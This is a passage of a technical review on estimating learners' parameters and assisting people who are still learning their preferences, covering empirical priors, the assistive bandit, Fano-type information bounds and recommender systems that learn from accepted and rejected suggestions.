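Researchers can also make estimates more stable by putting a prior on the parameters. *Empirical priors for reinforcement learning models* (Gershman, 2016) proposed deriving priors from an earlier dataset. The researcher fits the model to people in that dataset, fits a standard distribution to their estimates, and uses that distribution as the prior for new participants.

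Suppose earlier participants had an average learning rate of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new person's choices alone give an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2. If both distributions are normal, each number counts in proportion to one over its variance, which is 100 for the prior and 25 for the choices. The combined estimate is

(100 × 0.3 + 25 × 0.5)/125 = 0.34,

with a standard error of 0.09. This is less than half the original standard error, but four fifths of the precision comes from other people. With a prior centred on 0.6 instead, the same choices would give an estimate of 0.58.

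A prior has even more influence on the split between λ and β when there are only a few choices. If it favours the fast learner over the slow one by ten to one, the odds are still about ten to one after the ten rewarded choices in the earlier example. The researcher can report a precise estimate of λ even though the choices have determined only the product λβ.

Hierarchical models obtain the prior from the other participants in the same study. Pedersen and Frank (2020), in *Simultaneous Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Reinforcement Learning and Drift Diffusion Models*, say that this makes it easier to identify learning and choice parameters separately. Hierarchical models estimate a group's average well, but they pull the estimates for unusual individuals towards it. If patients and healthy participants share one prior, the estimated difference between the groups may also shrink.

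Recovery studies can make priors look more helpful than they are, because researchers often draw the simulated people from the same distribution they use as the prior. The Bayesian sampler in the table above had this advantage. Ballard and McClure found that combining priors with reaction times gave the best recovery in simulations. In real data, where the priors may have been wrong, they interfered with the improvement from reaction times.

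To find out how much the choices contribute to the estimates, a researcher can refit the model with a different prior and see how far the estimates move. Another check is to plot how well each combination of λ and β fits the choices, without any prior. For the slow and fast learners' first ten choices, the plot would show a long ridge of nearly equal fit along the curve λβ = 0.2.

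## How much information choices must carry for an assistant to help

An assistant that acts on an inferred preference changes which rewards the person sees next, whereas psychologists who estimate a person's learning rate leave that person's experience as it is. Chan and colleagues study this situation in the assistive bandit, where a robot shares control with someone who is still learning what they like. In their example, a robot helps someone organise their desk while they are still trying out arrangements.

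Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the pulls and rewards so far.
2. The robot sees the suggestion but has never seen a reward. It pulls the suggested arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid.

Regret depends on the arms the robot pulls, not the ones the person suggests. A robot that always accepts the suggestion does as well as the person alone. To do better, it can override mistakes or make the person try an arm they have neglected. But it never has more information about the arms than someone who saw every reward, so the team can't beat the best ordinary bandit algorithm.

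### Helping someone who already knows the arms

Suppose the person knows that A is better than B but suggests B by mistake 10% of the time. The robot can simply pull the arm that the person has suggested most often. The chance that B's count is level with A's or ahead of it after t suggestions is at most

exp(−t · (√0.9 − √0.1)²) = exp(−0.4t).

Adding this up over all rounds gives at most 2.5 wrong pulls in expectation. With a gap of 0.2, the team's total regret is at most 0.5, however long the game lasts. An efficient learner working alone has a regret of about 34 after a million choices, and that regret keeps growing.

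In general, the bound for each inferior arm i is its gap divided by (√p_A − √pᵢ)², where p_A is the probability that the person suggests the best arm and pᵢ is the probability that they suggest arm i.

### Helping someone who is still learning

The same robot can fail with a learner, because the arm a learner suggests most often may not be the best one. For example, the greedy learner described earlier picks B for the rest of the million rounds after one unlucky try of A, and loses about 200,000 when playing alone.

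A robot can prevent this if it sometimes explores on the person's behalf. For instance, it could alternate between A and B in rounds whose number is a perfect square, whatever the person suggests, and otherwise pull the arm suggested most often. In a million rounds, this gives 500 forced tries of each arm. As the person sees the rewards from A, its average rises towards 0.6, and the person starts to suggest it. The 500 forced tries of B reduce the total reward by only 100.

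Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of robot works for anyone who suggests the arm with the best current average more often than any other arm. Exploratory rounds must continue forever, so that every average approaches the true mean, but their share of all rounds must shrink to zero. The team's average loss per round then shrinks to zero too. This guarantee is weaker than the one a good learner can offer alone. If the exploratory rounds are those numbered with perfect squares, the loss from exploring grows as √T, much faster than log T.

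Now suppose the robot mistakes a greedy learner for someone who already knows the arms, so it never explores. One arm always pays 0.5. The other is new to the person and pays 1 with probability 0.6, so it is better by 0.1 on average. The person tries the new arm first, and with probability 0.4 it pays nothing. Its observed average is then 0, so the person suggests the familiar arm from that point on. If the robot settles ties by following the latest suggestion, it pulls the familiar arm in every later round, and the person never sees anything that would change their mind. The expected loss over a million rounds is at least 40,000. Chan and colleagues use a similar bandit to prove that the average loss of such a team need not shrink to zero.

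The robot can even make matters worse. Left alone, a person who picked at random in one round out of ten would soon retry the new arm and discover that it is better. The robot treats these experiments as mistakes and overrides them as long as the person has chosen the familiar arm most often, so the person learns nothing from suggesting the new arm.

In a 2026 blog post, *summarizing and reviewing my earliest ml research paper*, first author Lawrence Chan says he considers this failure the paper's main result, because a robot that ignores a person's learning may stop them from finding out what they want.

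### Fano's inequality

The robot can learn which arm is best only from the person's suggestions. If it pulls the best arm most of the time, Fano's inequality gives the minimum amount of information those suggestions must have carried.

Suppose each of K arms is equally likely to be the best one, J. The robot pulls its guess, Ĵ, and is wrong with probability f. Someone who knows the guess can resolve any remaining uncertainty about J by asking two questions. Whether the guess is right has an uncertainty of

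H₂(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

bits. If the guess is wrong, which happens with probability f, they must also ask which of the other K − 1 arms is best, and that takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Therefore

H(J|Ĵ) ≤ H₂(f) + f · log₂(K − 1).

The uncertainty before the guess was log₂ K bits. Subtracting what remains gives the information that the guess contains about the best arm:

I(J; Ĵ) ≥ log₂ K − H₂(f) − f · log₂(K − 1).

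By the data processing inequality, the record that the robot used must contain at least as much. Chan and colleagues use a simpler version. Since H₂(f) is never more than 1 and K − 1 is less than K,

information needed ≥ (1 − f) · log₂ K − 1.

For four arms and an f of 0.1, the simple version requires 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits, and the sharper version requires 2 − 0.469 − 0.158 = 1.37 bits. The table gives both for other numbers of arms at the same f.

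| Arms | Bits needed, simple version | Bits needed, sharper version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.37 |
| 16 | 2.60 | 3.14 |
| 100 | 4.98 | 5.51 |

With two arms, the simple version of the bound equals −f, so it doesn't require the choices to carry any information. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) warn about this case in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* and recommend the sharper version for it. With many arms, the difference of about half a bit between the two versions matters less.

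A minimum number of bits implies a minimum number of rounds. In the earlier two-armed example, the robot needs at least 0.53 bits to identify the better arm 90% of the time, and each payoff carries at most 0.029 bits. It therefore needs at least 19 payoffs (0.53/0.029, rounded up), even if every suggestion reveals the latest payoff exactly. If the person's suggestions are right about the payoff only 90% of the time, each carries at most 0.019 bits and the minimum rises to 29.

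### Enough bits may still not be enough

These minimums are necessary but not sufficient. A robot that sees every payoff in this example needs about 40 of them to be right 90% of the time, twice as many as the bound requires.

The suggestions can also carry enough bits but the wrong information. Suppose they tell the robot only which pair out of four arms contains the best one. That is 1 bit, more than the 0.8 bits in the simple version, but the robot still picks the wrong arm half the time. The sharper version has the same limitation. If the suggestions identify the best arm exactly in half of all games and only the right pair in the other half, they carry an average of 1.5 bits, more than 1.37, but the robot is still wrong 25% of the time.

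The required information depends on the robot's behaviour as well as the person's. For regret to grow only as log T, the chance of a wrong pull must generally fall roughly as 1/t, so the information must approach the full log₂ K bits. The person can't pass on what they haven't experienced, so Chan and colleagues conclude that the robot must make sure the team tries every arm often enough. A robot that always pulls the arm it currently thinks is best won't achieve logarithmic regret.

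### Counting the robot's own pulls

Chan and colleagues state their bound for the information in the person's suggestions alone. This is correct if the robot doesn't randomise, because the suggestions then fully determine its pulls, and the pulls add no information. If the robot does randomise, the bound must count the information in the suggestions and the pulls together.

Suppose one of four arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the others do so with probability 0.4, and the reward is otherwise 0. The person uses suggestions only to signal the reward, suggesting arm 1 after a 1 and arm 2 after a 0. The robot pulls arms at random for a long time and then pulls the one with the best record.

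Arm 1 comes up in 45% of the suggestions whichever arm is best, so the suggestions alone carry zero bits about the best arm. The robot also knows which arm it pulled before each suggestion, so it can calculate every arm's average payoff and will almost certainly find the best one. The 0.8 bits it needs for 90% accuracy come from the suggestions and pulls together.

According to Scarlett and Cevher, when an algorithm chooses later measurements based on earlier results, the information must include both the measurements and the results. They add that this information is at most the sum of what each result reveals, given the measurement that produced it. The minimum of 19 payoffs relies on this upper limit.

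Calculating the total exactly is often much harder. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) points out that mutual information depends on how the algorithm behaves over all T rounds, and proposes a version of Fano's method that avoids this difficulty. *On Bits and Bandits* (2024) extends Fano's inequality to lower bounds on regret.

### Why a poor strategy can be easy to assist

Win-stay-lose-shift, the rule of staying with an arm after a 1 and switching after a 0, is a poor strategy for a person working alone because they never settle on the better arm. If arm A gives a 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.4, the person leaves A after 40% of tries and B after 60%. In the long run they choose B 40% of the time, so over a million choices their expected total reward is 80,000 lower than if they had always chosen A.

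With a robot, the same strategy allows the best possible result. The robot compares each suggestion with its own previous pull, which paid 1 if the two match and 0 if they differ. It therefore knows all the payoffs before every new pull and can run any bandit algorithm as if it had seen them directly. This can cut the regret from 80,000 to about 34.

A greedy learner passes on much less information. Once A's average is well ahead of B's, the person suggests A whether the latest payoff was 1 or 0, so the suggestion reveals nothing about that payoff. Chan and colleagues call it surprising that a person who does better alone may do worse with a robot. In his review, Chan says this now seems fairly obvious to him, because informing a partner can be worth more than choosing well alone.

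The strategy tolerates some slips. If the person does the opposite of what it prescribes one time in ten, the robot sees apparent payoff rates of 0.58 and 0.42 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. The arms keep the same order, so the robot doesn't need to know how often the person slips. By the Lai–Robbins formula, slips at this rate raise the number of times the robot must try B in a million rounds from 170 to about 268, and the regret from 34 to about 54.

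The proof needs rewards that are either 0 or 1. If a film can be worth anything between 0 and 1 to a viewer, one suggestion can't convey the exact value. A viewer who stays with an arm after any reward above 0.5 reveals only how often each arm exceeds that threshold. An arm that always gives 0.6 would look better than one that gives 1 half the time and 0.4 otherwise, although the second arm has a higher mean of 0.7.

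### The 2019 simulations

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people. Each game had 50 rounds and four arms. Each arm paid 1 or 0, and its probability of paying 1 was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, the best of four such arms pays 0.8 per round and a random arm pays 0.5, so choosing at random gives an average regret of 15 per game.

The simulated learners followed one of five strategies:

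- Mostly greedy learners picked the arm with the best record 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise.
- Others followed win-stay-lose-shift.
- Others used Thompson sampling.
- "Noisy UCB" learners followed the upper credible limit model, a UCB-type rule with softmax noise that researchers have used to describe human behaviour.
- Gittins learners used the Gittins index, which is optimal for an endless game in which later rewards count for less.

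A sixth simulated person, the expert, already knew the arms and made occasional random mistakes.

The robot was a recurrent neural network, a program whose internal state carries information from one round to the next. The researchers trained a separate robot for each type of person, by trial and error on simulated games. Training used the rewards to improve the robot, but the robot received only suggestions and pulls as input.

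Over 100,000 games, win-stay-lose-shift with a robot had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without a robot. Assistance also reduced regret for the mostly greedy, Thompson sampling and noisy UCB learners, but slightly increased it for Gittins learners. A robot could have avoided this increase by accepting every suggestion, so training did not always find the best robot.

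The researchers then measured how much information the first five rounds contained about the best arm. Across a dozen strategies, this information had a correlation of −0.82 with assisted regret. This agrees with the theory, but most of the strategies were versions of the mostly greedy rule or Thompson sampling with different amounts of randomness, so the correlation partly reflects a single pattern, which is that less random learners within each family were easier to help.

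In other simulations, the robot and the person took turns, or the robot decided in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person choose. Win-stay-lose-shift has less of an advantage here because the person's choices take effect immediately, so a choice that gives the robot useful information may also earn less reward. When the robot could decide who chose, it typically began by pulling the arms evenly so that the person could learn about them, then let the person choose to see which arm they favoured, and finally pulled that arm itself. A robot trained on experts skipped the first step.

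### The cost of a wrong model

Two sets of results show what happens when the robot is wrong about how the person learns. In the first, an observer watched five choices without assisting and calculated a probability distribution over the arms' success probabilities. The table gives that distribution's log density at the true values. The starting distribution scores 0, so a negative number means the observer would have done better to ignore the choices.

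| Actual learner | Observer assumes the right strategy | Observer assumes an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Noisy UCB | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins | 0.94 | 0.20 |

Mistaking a learner for an expert made the inference worse in all five cases, and in three of them worse than having no data. Even with the right model, five choices by a Thompson sampler gave almost no information about the arms. The same choices scored 1.55 when they came from a correctly modelled expert.

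For the second set, the researchers paired each trained robot with every type of person. The next table shows how much reward the robot added or removed over 50 rounds. Each column is a strategy the researchers trained a robot on.

| Actual person | Mostly greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Noisy UCB | Gittins | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
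| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Noisy UCB | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Expert | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

The robot trained on experts reduced the reward of every learner except noisy UCB. It did the most harm to mostly greedy learners, and only a robot trained on their own strategy helped them. Modelling the person as some kind of learner is therefore not enough, although it usually does less damage than assuming they are an expert.

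The robot trained on mostly greedy learners was the safest, since it helped every type of learner except Gittins learners. The robot trained on Gittins learners was the worst. Chan and colleagues say that it hurt performance in every case, but their table shows a gain of 0.74 with noisy UCB.

Small differences in the table mean little, because training did not always find the best robot for each strategy. Thompson samplers and noisy UCB learners both did slightly better with a robot trained on a different strategy than with one trained on their own. Chan regrets not including more of the checks in which he compared the trained robots with exact solutions.

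### From simulated learners to people

None of these simulations involved real people. Chan now thinks the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and that applying the work to human data, even in a toy problem, would have been more valuable than most of the other theorems and experiments. He counts the information bound among the parts that mainly showed effort and competence. He still thinks the central idea is sound, because people often discover what they like only by experiencing it. The hard part is using this idea in a practical algorithm, and the paper avoided that by training a neural network on learners with known rules.

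In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested the opposite division of labour with human participants. They paired people with various bandit algorithms and measured how well each team did. Some teams did better than either the person or the algorithm alone. But an algorithm that did worse alone sometimes produced a better team. This resembles the result for win-stay-lose-shift, although here the algorithm's suggestions influenced the person. There were also signs that people explore in different ways and may do better with an algorithm that matches their own strategy.

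Known human biases complicate assistance further. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a person who follows a UCB rule but gives losses extra weight and exaggerates small probabilities. Unlike the robot in the original problem, the robot here learns after each pull which of three kinds of outcome occurred, though not what that outcome is worth to the person. It also knows the exact form and size of the bias, so it can estimate the distorted values from the person's choices and then undo the distortion.

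When the riskier of two arms was better, the simulated person earned 82.0 over 300 rounds alone and 84.1 with the robot, a gain that was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). An unbiased UCB learner earned 100.4. When the safer arm was better, the person's bias helped, and the robot reduced the person's earnings from 161.4 to 159.2.

Later theoretical work has changed the assumptions about what the person and the assistant know. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person knows their own preferences and the assistant sees the reward after each joint action, so the person's choices are no longer its only evidence. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) keeps the assumption that the person is still learning, and examines whether an algorithm should work with what they know now or give them opportunities to learn. The second option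 may take longer to show benefits but can lead to better decisions in the long run. For the same reason, the robot in the assistive bandit sometimes pulls an arm that nobody suggested.

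## Learning from accepted and rejected recommendations

The robot in the assistive bandit can pull an arm that nobody suggested, but a film recommender can only suggest films, which the user may decline. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) ask how many suggestions such a system needs to make to find the user's favourite of K items while the user is still learning what they like.

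In each round, the system offers one item and the user accepts or rejects it. A user who accepts receives a reward and updates their average reward for that item. The system records only whether the user accepted. Video platforms similarly can record clicks easily but struggle to measure satisfaction. An "item" can be a whole category, such as thrillers, so the system doesn't have to offer the same film repeatedly.

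### When the user rejects an item

The user keeps a confidence interval for each item. It extends above and below the item's average reward by a width of

√(2a · log(ρn)/nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of times the user has accepted item i and n is their total number of acceptances. The number a is the user's tendency to explore, and a larger a widens every interval. The factor ρ allows the user's confidence to change over time, but it never falls below a fixed value ρ₀. The examples here set ρ to 1. With an a of 1, the intervals are then those of a standard UCB rule.

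The user rejects an item only if its whole interval lies below another item's interval. Suppose a user with an a of 1 has accepted 75 thrillers and 25 comedies. The widths are 0.35 and 0.61, so the user rejects a comedy only if the average for comedies is at least 0.96 below the average for thrillers. (The rewards have a variance of 1.)

The system learns little from an acceptance, because the user accepts both items they like and items they are unsure about. It learns more from a rejection, which means that some other item looks clearly better to the user, but a rejection doesn't identify that item.

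Early rejections can be wrong, however. A user whose first comedy was terrible may reject the next one, and a rejected comedy can't improve their average for comedies. The user changes their mind only after accepting enough other items, which increases log n and widens the interval for comedies. For an item the user has tried once, the width is 2.1 after 10 total acceptances and 3.9 after 2,000.

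### The two-phase algorithm

Yao and colleagues therefore let the user gather experience before the system relies on a rejection. In Phase 1, the system offers one item repeatedly until the user rejects it, then moves to the next. Once the user has rejected every item, the system starts another round. The phase ends after N₁ acceptances.

In Phase 2, the system always offers the remaining item with the fewest acceptances and permanently drops an item when the user rejects it. It returns the last remaining item as its answer. This is a form of successive elimination in which the user makes the comparisons.

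To choose N₁, consider how the user could wrongly reject the best item in Phase 2. Either the best item's interval lies entirely below its true mean, or the rival's interval lies entirely above the rival's true mean. Each of these errors has a probability of at most

exp(−nᵢ · width²/2) = 1/(ρn)^a.

Phase 2 involves K − 1 rejections, so the total probability of error is at most 2(K − 1)/(ρ₀N₁)^a. To keep this below δ, Yao and colleagues set

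N₁ = (1/ρ₀) · (2K/δ)^(1/a).

The proof treats the time of each rejection as fixed in advance, although it depends on the rewards. Correcting this would add logarithmic factors.

The table shows the acceptances required in Phase 1 for 10 items when ρ₀ is 1.

| Tendency to explore, a | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000,000 | 400,000,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 45 | 141 |

For a user with a = 1, reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes Phase 1 ten times as long. Over the same range, log(1/δ) grows by only 50%, from 4.6 to 6.9.

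### The upper and lower bounds

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the algorithm finds the best item after a number of offers of at most order

(K/δ)^(1/a) + K · √((K/δ)^(1/a) · log(K/δ)) + (aK/Δ²) · log(K/(δΔ)),

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best items. The three terms cover the acceptances in Phase 1, the rejections in Phase 1, and Phase 2. For an a of 1 and a small δ, the total grows as 1/δ.

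The second term is small because each round of rejections lowers the user's highest average. The user rejects an item only if its average is well below another item's. So once the user has a little experience, every average at the end of a round is at least 2/√N₁ below the highest average at the start. The averages can't fall indefinitely, so Phase 1 has at most about √(2N₁ · log(2K/δ)) rounds. With 10 items and a δ of 0.01, this allows 174 rounds and 1,740 rejections.

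For the lower bound, take any c between 0 and 1/2. If δ is small enough, then for any algorithm there is a set of items on which it errs with probability at least δ unless it collects at least

δ^(−1/a + c)/ρ₀

acceptances. Since c can be tiny, this matches the upper bound's dependence on δ almost exactly. The bounds differ in their dependence on K, because the lower bound doesn't grow with the number of items.

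### How one bad experience can hide the best item

The proof compares two worlds. Thrillers have the same mean reward in both, while comedies are slightly better than thrillers in the first world and much worse in the second. Any other items are so bad that the user rejects them after one try.

Suppose the user's first comedy is a great disappointment. After N acceptances, the interval for comedies extends √(2a · log N) above that one reward. The user is still rejecting comedies at that point if the reward was lower than the mean for thrillers by slightly more than this width. In the first world, a normally distributed reward is that low with a probability of roughly

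exp(−(2a · log N)/2) = N^(−a),

apart from factors that change more slowly. In the second world, such rewards are common.

After this bad start, the user accepts only thrillers in both worlds, whatever the system offers, so in at least one world the system guesses wrong at least half the time. Keeping the error probability below δ therefore requires N^(−a) to be at most about 2δ, so N must be of order δ^(−1/a).

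In the published proof, the best item's lead shrinks as δ falls, which would make the problem harder even with visible rewards. But the argument also works with a fixed lead. The table assumes that comedies lead by 0.5 in the first world, that a is 1, and that the user's average for thrillers equals its true mean. The last column describes a system that has access to the rewards and can make the user try both items equally often.

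| Failure probability δ | Minimum acceptances when the user can refuse | Tries that are enough with visible rewards and no refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 350 | 290 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,500 | 360 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30,000 | 430 |

The values in the middle column grow roughly tenfold from row to row. The length of Phase 1 of the algorithm grows at the same rate but is over a thousand times as large, with 400,000 acceptances in the first row.

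### Early mistakes and hidden rewards

Yao and colleagues attribute the difference between 1/δ and log(1/δ) to learning from revealed preferences instead of rewards. Their proofs suggest a narrower cause: the user can give up on an item after one bad experience, and the system can't make them retry it.

Showing the system the rewards would not remove the 1/δ dependence. After the terrible first comedy, the system would see one reward that is typical of the second world and rare in the first. It would reasonably conclude that comedies are bad, which is false in the first world. A system that could make the user try both items equally often would need only on the order of log(1/δ) tries, even without seeing the rewards, because the user becomes exponentially less likely to reject the better item with more experience of both.

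Hidden rewards lengthen Phase 2, because the system has to wait until the user's own intervals separate. This phase takes on the order of log(1/δ) offers, as it would with visible rewards, but its length also grows in proportion to a. Phase 2 is therefore long when the user explores a lot, although Phase 1 is short.

### Simulated users

Yao and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 random sets of items for each setting. The best item led by 0.5, and the simulated users had a = 1. The table compares the algorithm on 20 items with track-and-stop, which is close to optimal when rewards are visible.

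| δ | Two-phase: offers | Two-phase: success | Track-and-stop: offers | Track-and-stop: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,113 | 100% | 3,107 | 96.6% |
| 0.01 | 4,017 | 100% | 3,223 | 94.7% |
| 0.005 | 7,827 | 100% | 5,983 | 97.9% |

Track-and-stop missed its target at the two smaller values of δ because it treats acceptances as independent rewards from a fixed distribution, so inaccurate early responses mislead it. Offering items uniformly at random and picking the one with the most acceptances did much worse, succeeding 47.6% of the time at δ = 0.01.

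The two-phase algorithm succeeded far more often than required, which suggests that Phase 1 was too long for these items. With δ = 0.01, Phase 2 used only 217 of the 4,017 offers. In another test, with a = 0.8, a much shorter Phase 1 reduced the number of offers from 29,895 to 1,651, while the success rate fell from 100% to 99.9%. Yao and colleagues leave the best choice of N₁ as an open problem.

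They also simulated users who accepted or rejected at random 10% of the time. The system now dropped an item in Phase 2 only after several rejections, about 12 for 20 items and a δ of 0.05. It succeeded 97.4% of the time and used 3,062 offers, compared with 10,097 for track-and-stop. However, random rejections accumulate, so even an item that the user always wants to accept would be rejected 12 times in about 240 offers. This remedy could therefore fail when the best items are close together and Phase 2 lasts longer.

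### When items share features

*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022), by Yao, Li and colleagues, models a user who learns about an item from experience with similar ones. As in the linear bandits described earlier, an item's mean reward is a weighted sum of its d features. The system offers two items at a time, and the user must choose one. The system tries to minimise regret, which here is the total amount by which both offered items fall short of the best one.

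This follow-up assumes less about how the user learns. The user's error in judging an item at round t can be as large as order t^γ/√n, where n is the number of items just like it they have consumed and γ is between 0 and 1/2. They may also add or subtract a bonus of similar size, so they can be optimistic in one round and pessimistic in the next. A user who follows a linear version of UCB has a γ near 0. When γ is 1/2, the errors need not shrink, and the system cannot achieve low regret.

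The system keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the weights it still considers plausible. If the user prefers item A to item B, the system discards the weights that would score B higher, draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest, and chooses the next pair to reduce the largest uncertainties. For a user who already knows their tastes, the error shrinks exponentially. With five features and a weight vector of length 1, about 320 choices guarantee an error below 0.01.

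If the user is still learning, the system shifts the cutting plane to leave a margin for their mistakes. When the margin would make the cut nearly useless, the system instead offers two items that both differ from what the user has mostly consumed, so the user learns something new whichever they choose. This avoids the problem of the single-offer model, where the user can keep refusing an unfamiliar item.

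The system's regret is at most of order d² · T^(1/2 + γ), apart from logarithmic factors, while no method can guarantee less than order d√T. The two bounds grow at nearly the same rate in T when γ is close to 0, but the best possible rate for larger γ is unknown. Halving the upper bound on average regret per round takes ten times as many rounds when γ is 0.2 and four times as many when γ is 0.

The upper bound requires an almost continuous set of items with a smoothly curved boundary, so it would not apply to a catalogue of a few dozen films. The system must also know limits on the size of the user's errors. In simulations that met these conditions, the method had lower regret than three existing algorithms for learning from paired choices. One of these algorithms performed fairly well for users with plenty of experience of every feature, but much worse for users whose experience was uneven.

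### Weaker assumptions about the user

Abdel Sadek and colleagues and Petriconi and colleagues also do without the exact decision rule, but their observers only watch the learner.

*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) lets the system attach payments, such as coupons, to items. The user does not use confidence intervals and picks the item with the highest average so far plus any payment. Without payments, the user would behave like the greedy learner described earlier. The smallest payment that brings the user back to an abandoned item equals the difference between the highest average and that item's average, so the system can search for this payment to learn how much better the user believes the leading item is.

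Their user may also explore by picking any other item in round t, as long as the probability of this shrinks at least as fast as √(log t/t). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the system's regret over T rounds grows at most as fast as √T without this exploration and T^(2/3) with it. The system maximises its own reward minus the payments, so these results don't show how quickly it finds the user's favourite item.

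Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, allow the user to misjudge items in any way, provided that the errors shrink over time at a known rate. The system again offers pairs from a continuous set, and the user's utility has a single peak. If the errors can total order T^0.75 over T rounds, every system's worst-case regret is at least of order d · T^0.75. Cheng and colleagues' method nearly achieves this bound. Known lower bounds for errors that need not shrink have the same form, which suggests that the user's gradual improvement may not make the problem easier. But the errors in this model shrink whatever the system recommends, so the system doesn't have to give the user the experience they need to improve.
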